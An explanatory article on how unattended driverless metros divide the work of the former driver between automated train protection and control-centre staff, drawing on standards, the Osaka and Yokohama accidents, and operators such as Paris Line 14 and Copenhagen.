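# Human fallback on unattended driverless metros and what it teaches about robots

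## What an unattended metro is and who does the driver's former work

An unattended metro is an urban railway whose trains need no staff on board in normal passenger service. Computers on the trains and along the line set the route, drive, brake, work the doors and bring trains out of the depot. Staff in a control centre supervise the trains, power, stations and passenger calls, and other staff go out to a train that has stopped and will not restart. The first unattended lines opened in Japan and France in the early 1980s. *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) counts sixty cities with at least one such line at the end of 2023. It was published by the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), whose members include operators and transport authorities.

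Unattended metros have carried large crowds without drivers for more than forty years, and they still keep people on call. They are a useful precedent for deciding how much human backup a fleet of robots needs, as long as it is clear which parts of the driver's job went to machines and which went to other people.

### The grades of automation

In ordinary speech, "driverless" describes any train that runs without a driver. In the railway standards, it means a train that still has an attendant on board, while running a train that needs no staff on board is called "unattended train operation".

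Automation, by the definition in UITP's *Automated metros*, is the transfer of responsibility for running trains from the driver to the train control system. The Grade of Automation (GoA) is a scale from 0 to 4 that records how far the transfer has gone. The international standard IEC 62267, on the safety of automated urban railways, splits the work into twelve basic functions and assigns each, grade by grade, to staff or to a technical system. The table appears in the Office of Rail and Road's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), the British rail regulator's guidance on unattended passenger trains. In shortened wording, and with one correction at GoA 2, it runs:

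| Function | GoA 0 | GoA 1 | GoA 2 | GoA 3 | GoA 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensure a safe route | Staff (system controls points) | System | System | System | System |
| Keep trains safely apart | Staff | System | System | System | System |
| Ensure a safe speed | Staff | Staff (system supervises in part) | System | System | System |
| Control acceleration and braking | Staff | Staff | System | System | System |
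| Prevent collisions with obstacles | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
| Prevent collisions with people | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
| Control passenger doors | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff or system | System |
| Prevent injuries between cars or at the platform edge | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff or system | System |
| Ensure it is safe to start | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff or system | System |
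| Put trains into and out of service | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| Supervise the state of the train | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| Detect and manage emergencies | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System and/or control-centre staff |

The correction concerns acceleration and braking at GoA 2. The regulator's copy assigns them to staff, which looks like a copying error. Klemenz and Norrenbrock (2014), in *Automated Metros*, assign them to the system, and Siemens, which is to automate Line 13 of the Paris metro, says the line's current GoA 2 equipment handles them.

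At GoA 0 the driver runs the train by sight, as on a tram in street traffic. At GoA 1 the driver still drives, but signalling keeps trains apart. Many conventional metros run at GoA 2; RATP (2016), the Paris operator, put 90% of its metro network at that level. The system runs the train to the next station, while a driver in the cab works the doors, checks that the train can safely leave and watches the track ahead. At GoA 3 nobody needs to watch the track. An attendant travels somewhere on the train, looks after passengers and, according to Klemenz and Norrenbrock, can drive by hand when something goes wrong.

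In the GoA 4 column, eleven of the twelve functions belong entirely to the technical system. The system already drives the train at GoA 3, so the main change at GoA 4 is the removal of the attendant, who could put the train into service, notice that something was wrong with it, and deal with smoke or a frightened passenger.

Only the emergency row still includes a role for people, and it covers very different jobs: running diagnostics on the train, detecting fire, smoke or a derailment, answering a passenger's call, and supervising an evacuation. Sensors can do the detecting. The "and/or" in the standard lets each railway decide whether people or equipment do the rest. A passenger who presses the emergency button expects a person to answer, and under the British guidance that person is a controller, a control-centre employee with authority over train movements.

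A controller has cameras and a loudspeaker but cannot lift anyone down from a carriage. Klemenz and Norrenbrock, consultants at DB International, think staff on board do not improve train availability but "could significantly increase passenger safety" in an emergency. They give no accident figures to support this, but their article otherwise favours unattended trains, so a bias towards staffed trains is unlikely to explain their view.

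Drivers also did work that the table doesn't list. The Office of Rail and Road mentions noticing track defects, failing infrastructure and severe weather, and responding to people's behaviour when no other staff are around. A railway that removes the driver needs another way to do this, perhaps with detectors on the trains or cameras at critical places. The regulator judges the outcome, which must be at least as good as drivers and signallers or controllers would achieve.

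### The equipment in the driver's place

Two systems divide the driving. Automatic train protection, the safety-critical one, enforces speed limits and the separation between trains, and applies the emergency brake if a train exceeds its limits. Automatic train operation drives within those limits, accelerating, coasting, braking and stopping the train at the right spot along the platform. If it brakes too late, the protection system stops the train anyway, so a fault in the driving software should cause delay and discomfort before it causes deaths. GoA 2 lines also have both systems, so their drivers already work under the supervision of automatic train protection.

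Controllers work through a third system, automatic train supervision, which displays where the trains are, compares their running with the timetable and requests routes for them. The interlocking, the logic that prevents conflicting routes, has to accept a request before a train may proceed. Through the supervision system, controllers can hold trains at stations, add one when a crowd arrives, or change to a timetable that planners have prepared for a degraded mode, meaning operation with some normal function lost. Klemenz and Norrenbrock list this flexibility among the main advantages of driverless lines, since nobody has to find a crew for the extra train or explain the new plan to each driver by radio.

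All of this depends on knowing where the trains are. Older signalling divides the track into fixed blocks and keeps a train out of any block that another train occupies, even if that train is at the far end. Communications-based train control, the usual choice for new lines, locates trains more precisely. In the arrangement RATP describes, each train radios its position to the computer for its zone of the line. The zone computer works with the interlocking and sends back a movement authority limit, the point beyond which the train must not go. A safety-critical unit on board keeps the train within that limit, and the exchange repeats continuously as the train ahead moves off.

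Radio signalling lets trains run closer together, because the gap between them can shrink towards the stopping distance plus a safety margin, whatever the length of the old blocks. A train's stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its rate of braking, so a train at 80 km/h that slows by one metre per second every second needs about 250 metres to stop. On Line 14 in Paris, trains run every 85 seconds in the morning peak, according to RATP's *Metro and RER increasing passenger capacity and safety*. Radio signalling does not by itself remove the driver. Klemenz and Norrenbrock point out that railways also install it on new lines that keep drivers, and they infer that making such a line unattended adds only marginally to the cost of the signalling.

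Platform doors deal with another part of the driver's job, watching the platform edge, where people stand closest to moving trains. They form a barrier along the edge, with openings that line up with the doors of a stopped train. Under the British guidance, the two sets of doors open and close together, and the train cannot leave until the system has proof that every door is closed, secured and clear of obstruction. Platform doors are a very common way to keep people off the track, but the British regulator does not require them for GoA 4. A railway can do without barriers if equipment checks the whole length of the gap between train and platform, and the track ahead, for obstacles.

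Cameras and voice links let control-centre staff see and hear some of what a person on the train would. Klemenz and Norrenbrock describe live video from inside the carriages, loudspeakers that staff can use to address passengers, and emergency call points that connect passengers to the control centre. They also note that sending so much video from moving trains requires a broadband radio network, which adds to the cost of the line.

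### From Kobe and Lille to lines that once had drivers

Lille, in northern France, is usually credited with the first automatic metro, although Kobe in Japan opened a fully automated line in 1981, according to UITP figures reported by Rail UK. President François Mitterrand attended the inauguration of Lille's first line on 25 April 1983, and Métropole Européenne de Lille (2023), the metropolitan authority, calls it the world's first automatic metro. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a metro, since Kobe's line is a light people mover serving an artificial island. A narrower claim appears in a description from before the Lille opening, held in the Archives de Lille, which presents the system, VAL (*véhicule automatique léger*, or light automatic vehicle), as one of the first to run without drivers under the conditions of urban mass transport and to be intended for that from the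 outset. Its designers planned for a city of about a million people and for 5,000 to 15,000 passengers an hour in each direction.

London's Docklands Light Railway followed in 1987. According to the Office of Rail and Road, its designers expressly intended it to run without drivers and to be capable of running unattended. But it keeps an attendant on board, and the regulator places it nominally at GoA 3 while noting that it could technically operate at GoA 4. A line's grade therefore depends on how the operator chooses to staff it as well as on its equipment. Some operators of newer lines also put a member of staff on every train even though the line can run without one, an arrangement called attended GoA 4.

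Paris brought unattended operation to a large, heavily used line when President Jacques Chirac inaugurated Line 14 on 15 October 1998. RATP's *Metro line 14* gives the line's present traffic as nearly 820,000 passengers on a weekday. Copenhagen opened its first two lines, M1 and M2, in 2002, and Metro Service, which runs them, added M3 in 2019 and M4 in 2020. All four lines run without drivers, but Metro Service's stewards travel among the passengers and can drive a train by hand if they need to. Singapore's North East Line, another high-capacity underground line, opened in 2003.

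Those railways were all new, so their builders could design the stations, trains and signalling together. Converting a line that already has drivers is harder, because passengers expect to keep using it during the work. RATP first did this with Line 1, which was more than a century old, and finished in 2012 without a major interruption to traffic. Line 4 came next, and Railway Gazette reported that its driver-operated trains shared the track with automatic ones for a period. RATP's chief executive, Jean Castex, called the project more challenging than Line 1.

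The last step in automating Line 4 came on 17 December 2023, and the official inauguration followed on 19 January 2024. Trackopedia's *Full automation of Paris metro line 4 completed* describes ten years of work, including more than five kilometres of platform doors at 29 stations. The work cost about €480 million, or some €34 million per kilometre for the 14-kilometre line. RATP (2024) counted only two lines on its network that had switched from drivers to automatic running while in service. Line 13 is to be the third, with new trains from 2027. Île-de-France Mobilités' *Line 4* also lists four new automatic lines around the capital, numbered 15 to 18.

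### How much of the world's metro runs unattended

According to UITP's latest worldwide count, published in May 2025, GoA 4 lines totalled 2,279 km on 31 December 2023, or 11% of the world's metro length. They made up 14% of the 831 metro lines, or roughly 115. In 2000, they totalled 205 km in 13 cities.

Most of the growth is recent. Unattended metros took 29 years from the Kobe opening to reach 500 km, and eight more to reach 1,000 km. UITP (2022) counted 62 lines in 2017 and 80 at the end of 2020. Total length then grew by 75% between 2020 and 2023. By 2023, Asia and the Pacific had 67% of the kilometres and Europe had 15%.

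That count is now well out of date. It predates Riyadh's six automated lines and, above all, a great deal of building in China. *越来越多中国城市应用全自动无人驾驶地铁* (毛 and 包, 2026), a Xinhua article on the spread of driverless metros, cites Chinese metro association figures showing that on 30 June 2026 China had 71 fully automatic lines in 25 cities, with 2,074 km of route, of which 1,925 km run at GoA 4. China alone then had about 85% as much unattended railway as UITP had counted worldwide two and a half years earlier. Tianjin has since opened its first GoA 4 line, with 21 stations on about 23 km.

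No one seems to have published a world total that includes the Chinese association's figure. RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study by RATP's international subsidiary, still puts the global network at just over 2,300 km, with 1,000 km in China, and cites a market analysis from February 2024. The Chinese association's figure for China is nearly double that, and is probably more reliable because it is newer and closer to the source. The association and UITP may also define "metro" differently, so adding the Chinese figure to UITP's older numbers for everywhere else would give only a rough total.

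Most new metro lines are now automated. In *No Need to Wait*, the Effective Transit Alliance, a New York advocacy group, argues for an automated line in the city. The group reports that 73% of new rapid transit lines in 2025 were automated, counting only lines fully separated from roads. Older networks change slowly, and at UITP's last count 89% of the world's metro length still ran at a lower grade of automation.

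## How the train protects itself before any person is involved

Controllers on an unattended metro can order a train to stop, but passengers' safety should not depend on how quickly they do it. When something goes wrong, equipment on the train or beside the track applies the brakes, and controllers often learn of the fault from the alarm that accompanies the braking. This works because a train has a safe state, a condition it can enter by itself in which it poses little immediate danger. That state is standing still, although a stopped train full of people becomes more dangerous over time.

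### What the system must prove before a train moves

A train needs authority from the signalling before it can start, and the system also needs positive confirmation that moving is safe. Under the Office of Rail and Road's guidance, a train that has the authority but lacks the confirmation must be incapable of moving. The proof required depends on where the train is:

| Situation | Proof required before the train can move |
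|---|---|
| Entering service | Confirmation from the train's own control system; no outstanding alarm on the train or elsewhere in the system; outside doors closed and locked; no outstanding maintenance or technical restriction |
| Leaving a platform | No outstanding alarm; train doors and any platform doors closed, secured and clear; no obstacle beside the train or on the track ahead |
| Stopped between stations | Confirmation from the train's own control system that it is in a safe condition to move |

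If a bag is caught in a door, the doors reopen and start to close again. After a set number of attempts, controllers receive an alarm, and the doors stay open until an authorised person resets them. Even a controller cannot start the train while the obstruction remains. Between stations, if confirmation does not arrive within a set time, the operator must treat the train as failed and begin recovering it.

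The line also needs checking. If unattended running has stopped for more than 24 hours, the British regulator wants a train other than an unattended passenger train to run the whole line before normal service resumes. After repairs, a train without passengers has to go through the affected section. If that train is unattended, it must go slowly enough for its obstacle detector to stop it before a collision.

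### What stops a moving train

Once a train is moving, several events bring on the brakes without anyone's decision. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021), on an accident in Yokohama, gives the list for one type of train, which includes excess speed, loss of the speed signal from the track, a door that is not properly closed, low air pressure and backward movement. The British guidance adds some events that a driver might otherwise have felt or seen:

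- **Derailment.** The train must detect that its running gear has left the rails, apply the brakes and alert controllers. This applies in depots too.
- **An obstacle ahead.** Where safety requires it and it is reasonably practicable, the train must detect an obstacle in its path and brake. The detector should look further ahead as speed rises.
- **An obstacle at the platform edge.** If equipment detects one while any part of a departing train is still in the platform, the train makes an emergency stop. The next train cannot enter until staff have found the cause and reset the system.
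- **Unauthorised door opening.** The train makes an emergency stop, controllers receive an alarm, and the electrical supply is cut.

A passenger's emergency alarm holds a train that is standing at a platform and stops one that is still leaving. If the alarm is raised between stations, controllers direct the train to stop at the next suitable point, where help can reach it.

Under the British guidance, either controllers or equipment must promptly stop other trains approaching the site of a derailment or an unauthorised door opening. This is the one job the guidance may leave to controllers that could be urgent. A railway that doesn't want to rely on controllers acting quickly has to use equipment.

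Most of these protections use fail-safe design, in which losing a signal has the same effect as an order to stop. In a simple fail-safe brake circuit, an electric current holds the emergency brake off. A broken wire or a flat battery interrupts the current, and the brake comes on. Radio signalling can work the same way, so that the train brakes if valid messages stop arriving. Designers then don't have to predict every way a link might break, as long as every break stops the train.

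### Stopping from 80 km/h

Powell, Fraszczyk and colleagues (2016), in *Potential Benefits and Obstacles of Implementing Driverless Train Operation*, studied whether the Tyne and Wear Metro in north-east England could run without drivers. Its trains had a top speed of 80 km/h (22 metres per second) at the time, and the researchers put full braking in normal service at about 1.3 metres per second per second. If the emergency brake achieves the same rate, a train at top speed stops in 17 seconds and 190 metres.

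A driver's reaction time gives some idea of a controller's, which is harder to determine. Jiji Press' *非常ブレーキ「1.8秒以内」 現場前の信号、反応「困難」* (2021) covers the official findings on a staffed express that hit a truck in Yokohama in September 2019. The driver needed to apply the emergency brake within 1.8 seconds of a flashing stop signal becoming visible. He applied the weaker service brake after about four seconds, and investigators thought poles beside the track might have kept him from noticing the signal sooner.

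A controller is likely to be slower, because they are watching a whole line and have to work out from a camera picture what has happened. The British guidance removes one step by requiring the relevant camera view to appear on the screen as soon as an emergency alarm goes off. Ten seconds to notice the alarm, look at the picture and order a stop seems a reasonable assumption. The table compares this with immediate automatic braking and with the express driver's four seconds.

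| Braking rate (m/s²) | Braking time | Distance if brakes act at once | After a 4-second delay | After a 10-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 17 s | 190 m | 279 m | 412 m |
| 0.75 | 30 s | 329 m | 418 m | 551 m |
| 0.55 | 40 s | 449 m | 538 m | 671 m |

At the highest braking rate, waiting ten seconds for a controller to act more than doubles the stopping distance. A train that braked automatically would have slowed to about 33 km/h by then.

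The two lower rates are targets for automatic driving above ground on London's Central line, one for normal conditions and one for slippery rails. An emergency brake may slow a train faster, but it still needs grip. Light rain and fallen leaves can more than double the distance a train needs to stop, so the British regulator wants unattended systems to detect poor grip and alert controllers. Slippery rails also reduce how many trains a line can carry. Powell and colleagues simulated the busiest part of the Tyne and Wear Metro and found that automatic driving with modern signalling could raise the service from 20 trains an hour to 30, but only to 23 on slippery rails.

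### What the closed track keeps out

Even if a fast train brakes immediately, it cannot stop in time for someone who steps off a platform 20 metres ahead, so unattended metros depend heavily on keeping people and objects off the track. Powell and colleagues note that most of the track used by driverless trains is in tunnels or on elevated structures, which are hard to wander onto. The Office of Rail and Road also wants an alert in the control centre whenever someone uses an official access route to the line. Trains may not keep running unattended on track where staff know, or have good reason to suspect, that a person is present.

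The Tyne and Wear Metro shows how much work it would take to make a more open line driverless. It runs mostly at ground level, and trespassing was a daily problem. Conversion would probably mean building stronger fences, some close to people's homes, and closing or bridging five road crossings. The Metro also shares tracks with main-line trains. The two types of train share a platform at Sunderland but have their doors in different places, so platform doors built for one would not suit the other. Powell and colleagues concluded that the line was not a particularly promising candidate for driverless trains.

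When Powell and colleagues wrote, about 85% of stations on automated lines had platform doors or gates, and the other 15% used infrared scanners or similar equipment to detect intrusions. Detectors protect people less well than doors or gates because someone can still fall directly in front of a train. Detectors can also stop trains when nobody is there.

Copenhagen had this problem at its above-ground stations. Cox (2014), operations manager at Metroselskabet, the company that developed the metro, wrote in *Copenhagen Metro* that the platform obstacle detection was "very sensitive to false activations", which disrupted the service. Cox gave no count of the false stops, but trains were running every two minutes at peak times, so even a few minutes' stop would delay the trains behind. The company wanted to run trains more often without multiplying these delays, and decided to replace the detectors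 with platform gates at 12 stations, with the work due to finish in 2015.

A less sensitive detector would have caused fewer false stops but might have missed a real person. Gates avoid much of that trade-off because they keep people off the track. But gates also cause delays. Powell and colleagues report that passengers' misuse of doors is typically the most common cause of delay on unattended lines.

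### Osaka, 1993

Fences and platform doors don't help when the train itself moves wrongly. Osaka's rubber-tyred Nanko Port Town Line had run unattended for about two years when a train hit the buffer at its Suminoekoen terminus on 5 October 1993. More than 200 people were hurt, according to the news site grape Japan.

According to press coverage of the transport ministry's interim findings that November, a bad connection in a relay circuit kept the brake command from getting through. In a fail-safe circuit, the same bad connection would have applied the brakes. No other protection stopped the train in time. The line reopened after six weeks with drivers on board and did not return to unattended operation until February 2000.

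### Yokohama, 2019

The investigation into the Yokohama accident gives a much fuller account of how such a failure can get past several layers of protection. On the evening of 1 June 2019, a five-car train on the Kanazawa Seaside Line was due to leave the Shin-Sugita terminus with 25 passengers. It set off backwards and, eight seconds later, hit the buffer at the end of the track at 25 km/h. The buffer was designed for only 10 km/h. Seventeen passengers were injured, twelve of them seriously.

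Two controllers were watching the line's trains and stations. They had no warning before the train left, and the first sign of trouble on their screens was its emergency brake coming on as it crashed. A passenger then told them over the emergency call system that the train had run the wrong way.

The cause was a broken wire. Two wires told the motors which way to turn, and Ishida and Yamamoto (2022), in *Accident investigation of an automated guideway transit running in reverse*, set out how the motor controllers responded to each combination:

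| Outbound wire | Inbound wire | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Live | Dead | Drive outbound |
| Dead | Live | Drive inbound |
| Live | Live | Stop |
| Dead | Dead | Keep the last direction |

The last row shows the flaw: a broken wire left the motors able to run when they should have lost power. The outbound wire broke during a trip about an hour before the accident. The train finished that trip because the motor controllers kept the last direction setting, and it returned normally using the inbound wire. At Shin-Sugita, the system switched to outbound again. Neither wire was now live, so the motors kept the inbound setting from the previous trip and drove the train inbound.

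Before the train could depart, equipment at the station had to confirm that the train had set its direction to outbound. This check did not catch the fault because the train's confirmation signal came from a separate pair of wires, which selected the leading cab and were working normally. The Japan Transport Safety Board found that six other operators of unattended lines compared several sources of direction information and kept the train still if they did not match.

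The train also had a detector for backward movement, but it worked only when one of the two direction wires was live, so the break that sent the train backwards also disabled the detector. The train was not speeding either, since the signal allowed 40 km/h. A protected zone near the buffer should have triggered the brakes, but the active antenna was at the far end of the train and was still 86 millimetres short of the zone when the train hit the buffer.

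The wire had thin, lightweight insulation, which vibration had worn through against an unprotected steel edge. Inspectors had recorded the wiring as good at a monthly inspection eleven days earlier, but the damaged section was hard to see or reach. The circuit breaker didn't trip because it also supplied the motor controllers and so had a higher rating. The investigators thought that a smaller breaker serving only the direction circuit would probably have tripped, applied the emergency brake and prevented the accident.

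The companies involved had held more than sixty design meetings without settling who was responsible for the system as a whole. The operator thought the train builder was responsible, but the builder left the safety of each device to its maker. The builder believed the motor controllers used their stored direction only for braking. The controllers' manufacturer also used it for driving, and assumed that other circuits would withhold power if the direction signal was missing, as they generally do on ordinary trains.

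A journalist writing for grape Japan thought a driver would have prevented the crash, and rough arithmetic supports this. Assuming the train accelerated steadily and could brake at 1.3 metres per second per second, someone on board had about five seconds after it began to move to apply the brakes and still stop short of the buffer. That is tight but possible for a driver who feels the train going the wrong way. A controller with no alarm and a whole line to watch could not realistically have reacted in that time. The Japan Transport Safety Board also expects crew on a staffed train to notice such a movement and stop it, and says that an unattended system must detect it without them.

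Other Japanese operators posted watchers on the platforms where trains began their journeys. The transport ministry's study group on unattended railways (2019) agreed on 14 June that the operators could withdraw the watchers, after checks showed that a similar break would prevent their trains from running. Controllers monitored departures more closely while the operators looked for other possible causes of reverse running.

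The Yokohama operator ran its trains manually at first and tested the repaired automatic system in late August. The operator protected the wiring, made the direction check use the same wires as the motors, and reprogrammed the motor controllers to drive only when exactly one direction wire is live. The train now applies its emergency brake if the wheels turn while both wires are dead.

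## What control-centre staff see, decide and cannot override

The controllers in Yokohama had no chance to prevent the crash, but controllers have more time for most decisions. They decide whether a growing crowd needs another train, when a maintenance crew may go onto the track, and whether a train that has braked for an obstacle can carry on. They work from a room that may be kilometres away, using alarms, cameras and voice links, and the protection system limits what they can order.

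### Jobs in the control room

Copenhagen's metro and its control room operate day and night. Metro Service's *Working in the Control Room* lists three jobs there: traffic controller, passenger information operator and control room supervisor.

Traffic controllers manage the trains, monitor the metro's technical systems, coordinate the people working on the track and in the stations, and tell the stewards on the network what is happening. According to Metro Service's *Traffic Controller*, applicants have to pass a logic test and get medical authorisation from the Danish rail authority.

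Passenger information operators mainly make announcements, update the information screens and answer calls from the call points on trains and in stations, according to Metro Service's *Passenger Information Operator*. They also watch the track, the stations and some of the equipment. Other staff manage the traffic, so the operator talking to a frightened passenger does not have to do both at once.

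Metro Service names the supervisor's job without describing it, but Line 14 in Paris gives an idea of what it involves. In *Les vertus silencieuses du management de la ligne 14*, Dunant (2008), the line's director at the time, described a shift of one principal supervisor and one or two assistants, who were former drivers. The principal supervisor was an experienced manager with full responsibility for running the line, which then carried 450,000 passengers a day.

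Line 14 also put the people who run trains, maintain equipment and manage stations in one place, which RATP had never done before. Joseph, Thiéry and colleagues (2002), in *La mise en service de Meteor*, observed the supervisors at work. Staff could deal with faults in escalators, lifts, ticket gates and cameras from their consoles. Operations and maintenance staff shared a radio channel, so each group knew what the other was doing. The supervisors still relied heavily on paper. They used coloured notes to track where the mobile teams were, because the situation changed constantly, and kept a log of incidents for their colleagues.

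In 2008, most Paris metro lines shared one large control centre. Dunant warned that if each line had its own control room, staff in different rooms could come to apply the railway's safety rules differently.

Each person in the control room also needs clear limits on their authority. *ROCC and Role* (Abbott, 2019), a paper by an engineer at the consultancy Jacobs, describes the usual arrangement. The control centre has authority over the trains on its line or network, but may hand control of a local area, such as a depot, to the staff there. Maintenance staff can generally see the state of the equipment but can command only specialised maintenance functions.

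### Routine work

On an ordinary day the supervision system spaces the trains and controllers check the spacing. Dunant said that outside the peaks Line 14 more or less ran itself. Its doors close on schedule, whereas drivers sometimes wait for passengers running for the train, which delays every train behind. The control room was still busy, because supervisors had large crowds to watch and many other tasks.

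Adding a train takes only a command if one is available, but stations need room for the passengers who get off. In 2008 Line 14 ran a train every 100 seconds in the morning peak, each with an official capacity of 722. During the strikes of autumn 2007 the line carried far more people than that, and Dunant described the difficulty of receiving 1,000 passengers every 90 seconds at stations such as Châtelet. The crowds then spread to the connecting lines, so RATP coordinated decisions about extra trains across the network.

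Closing track for maintenance needs more planning in Copenhagen than on a metro that shuts at night. *Copenhagen Metro 24/7 system* describes nightly four-hour slots when crews work on one track while trains use the other. The traffic controller has to keep trains running in both directions on the open track and know where the crews are. The Office of Rail and Road says people should not routinely work close to unattended trains, and that if safety requires them to, unattended running should normally stop.

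Control-centre staff also deal with a steady flow of small passenger problems. In Lille, three operators handle 700 calls a day from the metro's 600 access gates, or about one every two minutes averaged over a full day, according to Codra (2021), which supplied the control software. The operator sees and hears the caller, decides whether that person has a right to pass, opens the gate or refuses, and logs the decision, according to a French account of the same system, also from Codra (2021). This work has little to do with driving trains, but a metro with few station staff needs someone to do it.

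### When something goes wrong

Abbott distinguishes normal operation from degraded and emergency modes. Normal operation includes small delays that the railway can recover from quickly. One failed train door, or a failed computer with a working backup, need not affect the service. But if nobody repairs the computer and the backup then fails, the line may have to run in a degraded mode. Much of a controller's work is therefore dealing with small faults while trains are still running normally.

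According to Metro Service's *The Metro*, more than 99% of the Copenhagen metro's 12 million departures a year are on time, which leaves at most about 330 late departures a day. One delayed train can depart late from many stations, so the number of separate incidents is probably much smaller.

Under the British guidance, a train must automatically report any safety-critical fault to the control centre. Controllers then decide, within the operator's rules, whether to withdraw the train at the next opportunity or stop it at once and arrange help for the passengers. If there is an emergency at a station, they can stop trains before the station or run them through it without stopping. A train may not run unattended into a place with a known fire unless an authorised person has recorded what is thought to have caused the fire, that it does not endanger the train, and that it is safe to continue.

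### A passenger alarm, step by step

Suppose that someone falls ill between two stations and another passenger presses the emergency button. On a line that follows the British guidance, this happens next:

1. The train alerts the control centre and keeps running.
2. The relevant camera view opens automatically on a controller's screen.
3. The passenger and the controller talk. Every carriage must have a two-way voice link, including at any wheelchair space, and the train must alert controllers if a link stops working.
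4. The controller directs the train to stop at the next suitable point, usually a station, where railway staff or the emergency services can reach it.
5. After they have dealt with the problem, a controller resets the alarm so that the train can leave.
6. The controller records the incident as the operator's rules require.

The controller may have little time to work out what is wrong before the train reaches the station. Siemens gives Line 14's average speed as 40 km/h including stops, or a kilometre every minute and a half. When a passenger calls from any train on the line, staff can watch the scene live.

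At a platform, the alarm holds a standing train until a controller resets or overrides it. If someone presses the alarm when no train is at the platform, the next train must come in slowly enough for its obstacle detector to stop it before a collision.

Seeing the passenger makes the conversation easier. Joseph and colleagues found that staff who could see the caller could give directions such as "behind you" or "the button below". Their examples came mostly from stations, such as a broken lift or a door that someone could not open, and in most cases staff still had to go there to solve the problem.

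### Who can let a stopped train go

After some automatic stops, the British regulator requires a person to investigate before the train carries on. The rule applies when a train has stopped for an obstacle, when a door has failed to close after the set number of attempts, and when someone has opened a door without authorisation. An authorised and competent person must record three things before allowing the train to move:

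- the suspected cause of the stop
- that the cause has been resolved, and how
- that it is safe to continue

Under this wording, the cause only has to be "suspected", but a controller who sees nothing on the camera and suspects a false alarm still has to explain how the problem was resolved. That should discourage staff from resetting an alarm simply because it has been false many times before.

The guidance does not require the authorised person to be at the train. A controller could make the decision from the control room if the pictures and other evidence were good enough; otherwise, someone would have to go and look. The rule could therefore be burdensome on a line with frequent false alarms, such as Copenhagen's before platform gates replaced the oversensitive detectors.

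### What controllers cannot override

The record does not by itself make a train move. The protection system must also have its own evidence that movement is safe, and no controller's order can replace it. The main limits under the British guidance, together with those that the signalling imposes, are as follows:

| Controller's order | Result |
|---|---|
| Hold a train at a platform | Allowed |
| Make trains skip a station in an emergency | Allowed |
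| Stop a faulty train or withdraw it from service | Allowed |
| Override a passenger alarm at a platform | Allowed within the operator's rules |
| Restart a train after it has stopped for an obstacle | Allowed only after an authorised person has made the required record and the train has confirmed that it is safe to move |
| Send the next train into a platform after an emergency stop for an obstacle at its edge | Blocked until staff have found and resolved the cause and reset the system |
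| Start a train with a door not proved closed and locked | Blocked |
| Start a train between stations without its confirmation that it is safe to move | Blocked |
| Set a route that conflicts with another | Blocked by the interlocking |

Controllers can stop a train on their own judgement, but they can start one only if the equipment allows it. An unnecessary stop usually causes a delay, whereas an unsafe start could drag someone whose coat is caught in a door, and the controller might not be able to see the coat on camera.

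Passenger alarms are treated differently from doors because they usually signal something that equipment cannot measure, such as an illness or a fight, so a person has to judge when it is over. A sensor can check a door's physical state, and a controller looking at a screen is unlikely to be more accurate.

If a door is properly closed but a faulty sensor does not register this, the train stays where it is with everyone on board, and staff have to go to it. A remote override would get the train moving sooner, but a controller could also use it by mistake when the sensor had correctly detected that a door was not closed. The regulator accepts the delay to avoid that risk.

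These blocks work only for conditions that the equipment actually checks, and the Yokohama train had passed all its departure checks.

Controllers also need to know which rules apply to a train at any moment. The guidance says it must be clear to them when unattended operation is active. This matters on lines such as Line 14, where RATP designed the system to let trains with drivers run among the automatic ones.

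### What drivers noticed

Helsinki planned to fully automate its metro in 2014, and Finnish researchers studied what its drivers contributed. For *Unraveling Metro Train Driver's Work* (2010), they interviewed 12 people, observed four and held a workshop to discuss the material. They found that drivers drove the trains and worked the doors, but also kept track of what was happening around the train and helped different parts of the metro organisation communicate.

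The journal version, *Hidden roles of the train driver* (2011), describes drivers as anticipating, observing, interpreting and reacting to events around them. It concludes that automation could reduce service quality and raise safety issues unless the railway provided for these roles in some other way.

The study usefully lists what drivers do, but it cannot show how much service or safety would suffer without them. The sample was small, the metro organisation chose the participants, and drivers facing automation had a reason to stress the value of their work. The prediction also remains untested in Helsinki, where Metropolitan Area Transport's *Become a driver* still advertises for metro drivers.

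The list points to a weakness of control rooms. A driver sees one train's surroundings continuously, while a controller watches a whole line and gets a close view of a train mainly when an alarm goes off. If a passenger looks unwell or a stretch of track starts to sound different, the controller may not know unless someone reports it. RATP Dev's *Libérer tout le potentiel du métro automatique*, the French edition of the company's 2026 study, suggests that AI tools can help control centres follow crowds and notice unusual situations earlier, which would be useful for problems visible on camera.

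Experienced drivers can also bring some of this knowledge into the control room. Dunant recalled that the supplier's engineers had trouble getting the trains to run smoothly during the testing of Line 14, and that former drivers who joined the control room resolved most of the problems within days. He was a manager describing a recruitment policy he supported, but it is believable that people who had spent years driving trains would recognise faults the engineers had missed.

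Copenhagen had no metro drivers to recruit when its metro opened. Metro Service says its control-room staff come from very different backgrounds, and it trains them itself. The metro's punctuality suggests that a line can run well without former drivers in the control room, but it is weak evidence of how staff would handle a rare emergency.

### Errors and quiet shifts

Controllers make mistakes too. A study by Community of Metros, a benchmarking group for metro operators, found that human failure caused most collisions and derailments among the metros it covered. The two strongest influences were miscommunication and multitasking. The study's summary does not separate drivers' errors from controllers', so it cannot show how error-prone control rooms are. According to the summary, precautions designed mainly for drivers, such as checking that people are rested and fit for duty, are becoming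 just as important for control-centre staff. Half the metros used a checklist or declaration to check drivers' fitness.

Both problems could arise in a control room during an incident, when a controller may have to talk to a passenger, send staff to the train and hold the trains behind it. Copenhagen's separate jobs reduce the need to do all this at once, but two people then have to keep each other informed, which creates more chances for misunderstanding.

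Long quiet periods create a different risk. Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich, in *Automation in Railway*, report that even GoA 2 leaves railway staff with fewer active tasks and more monitoring. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, argued in 2019 conference slides that people are poor at watching a system that rarely needs them, yet have to take over when it fails. This is a general argument about automation, not a measurement from metro control rooms. The gate calls in Lille and the crowds on Line 14 suggest that controllers are often busy, but answering calls gives them little practice at dealing with a stopped train.

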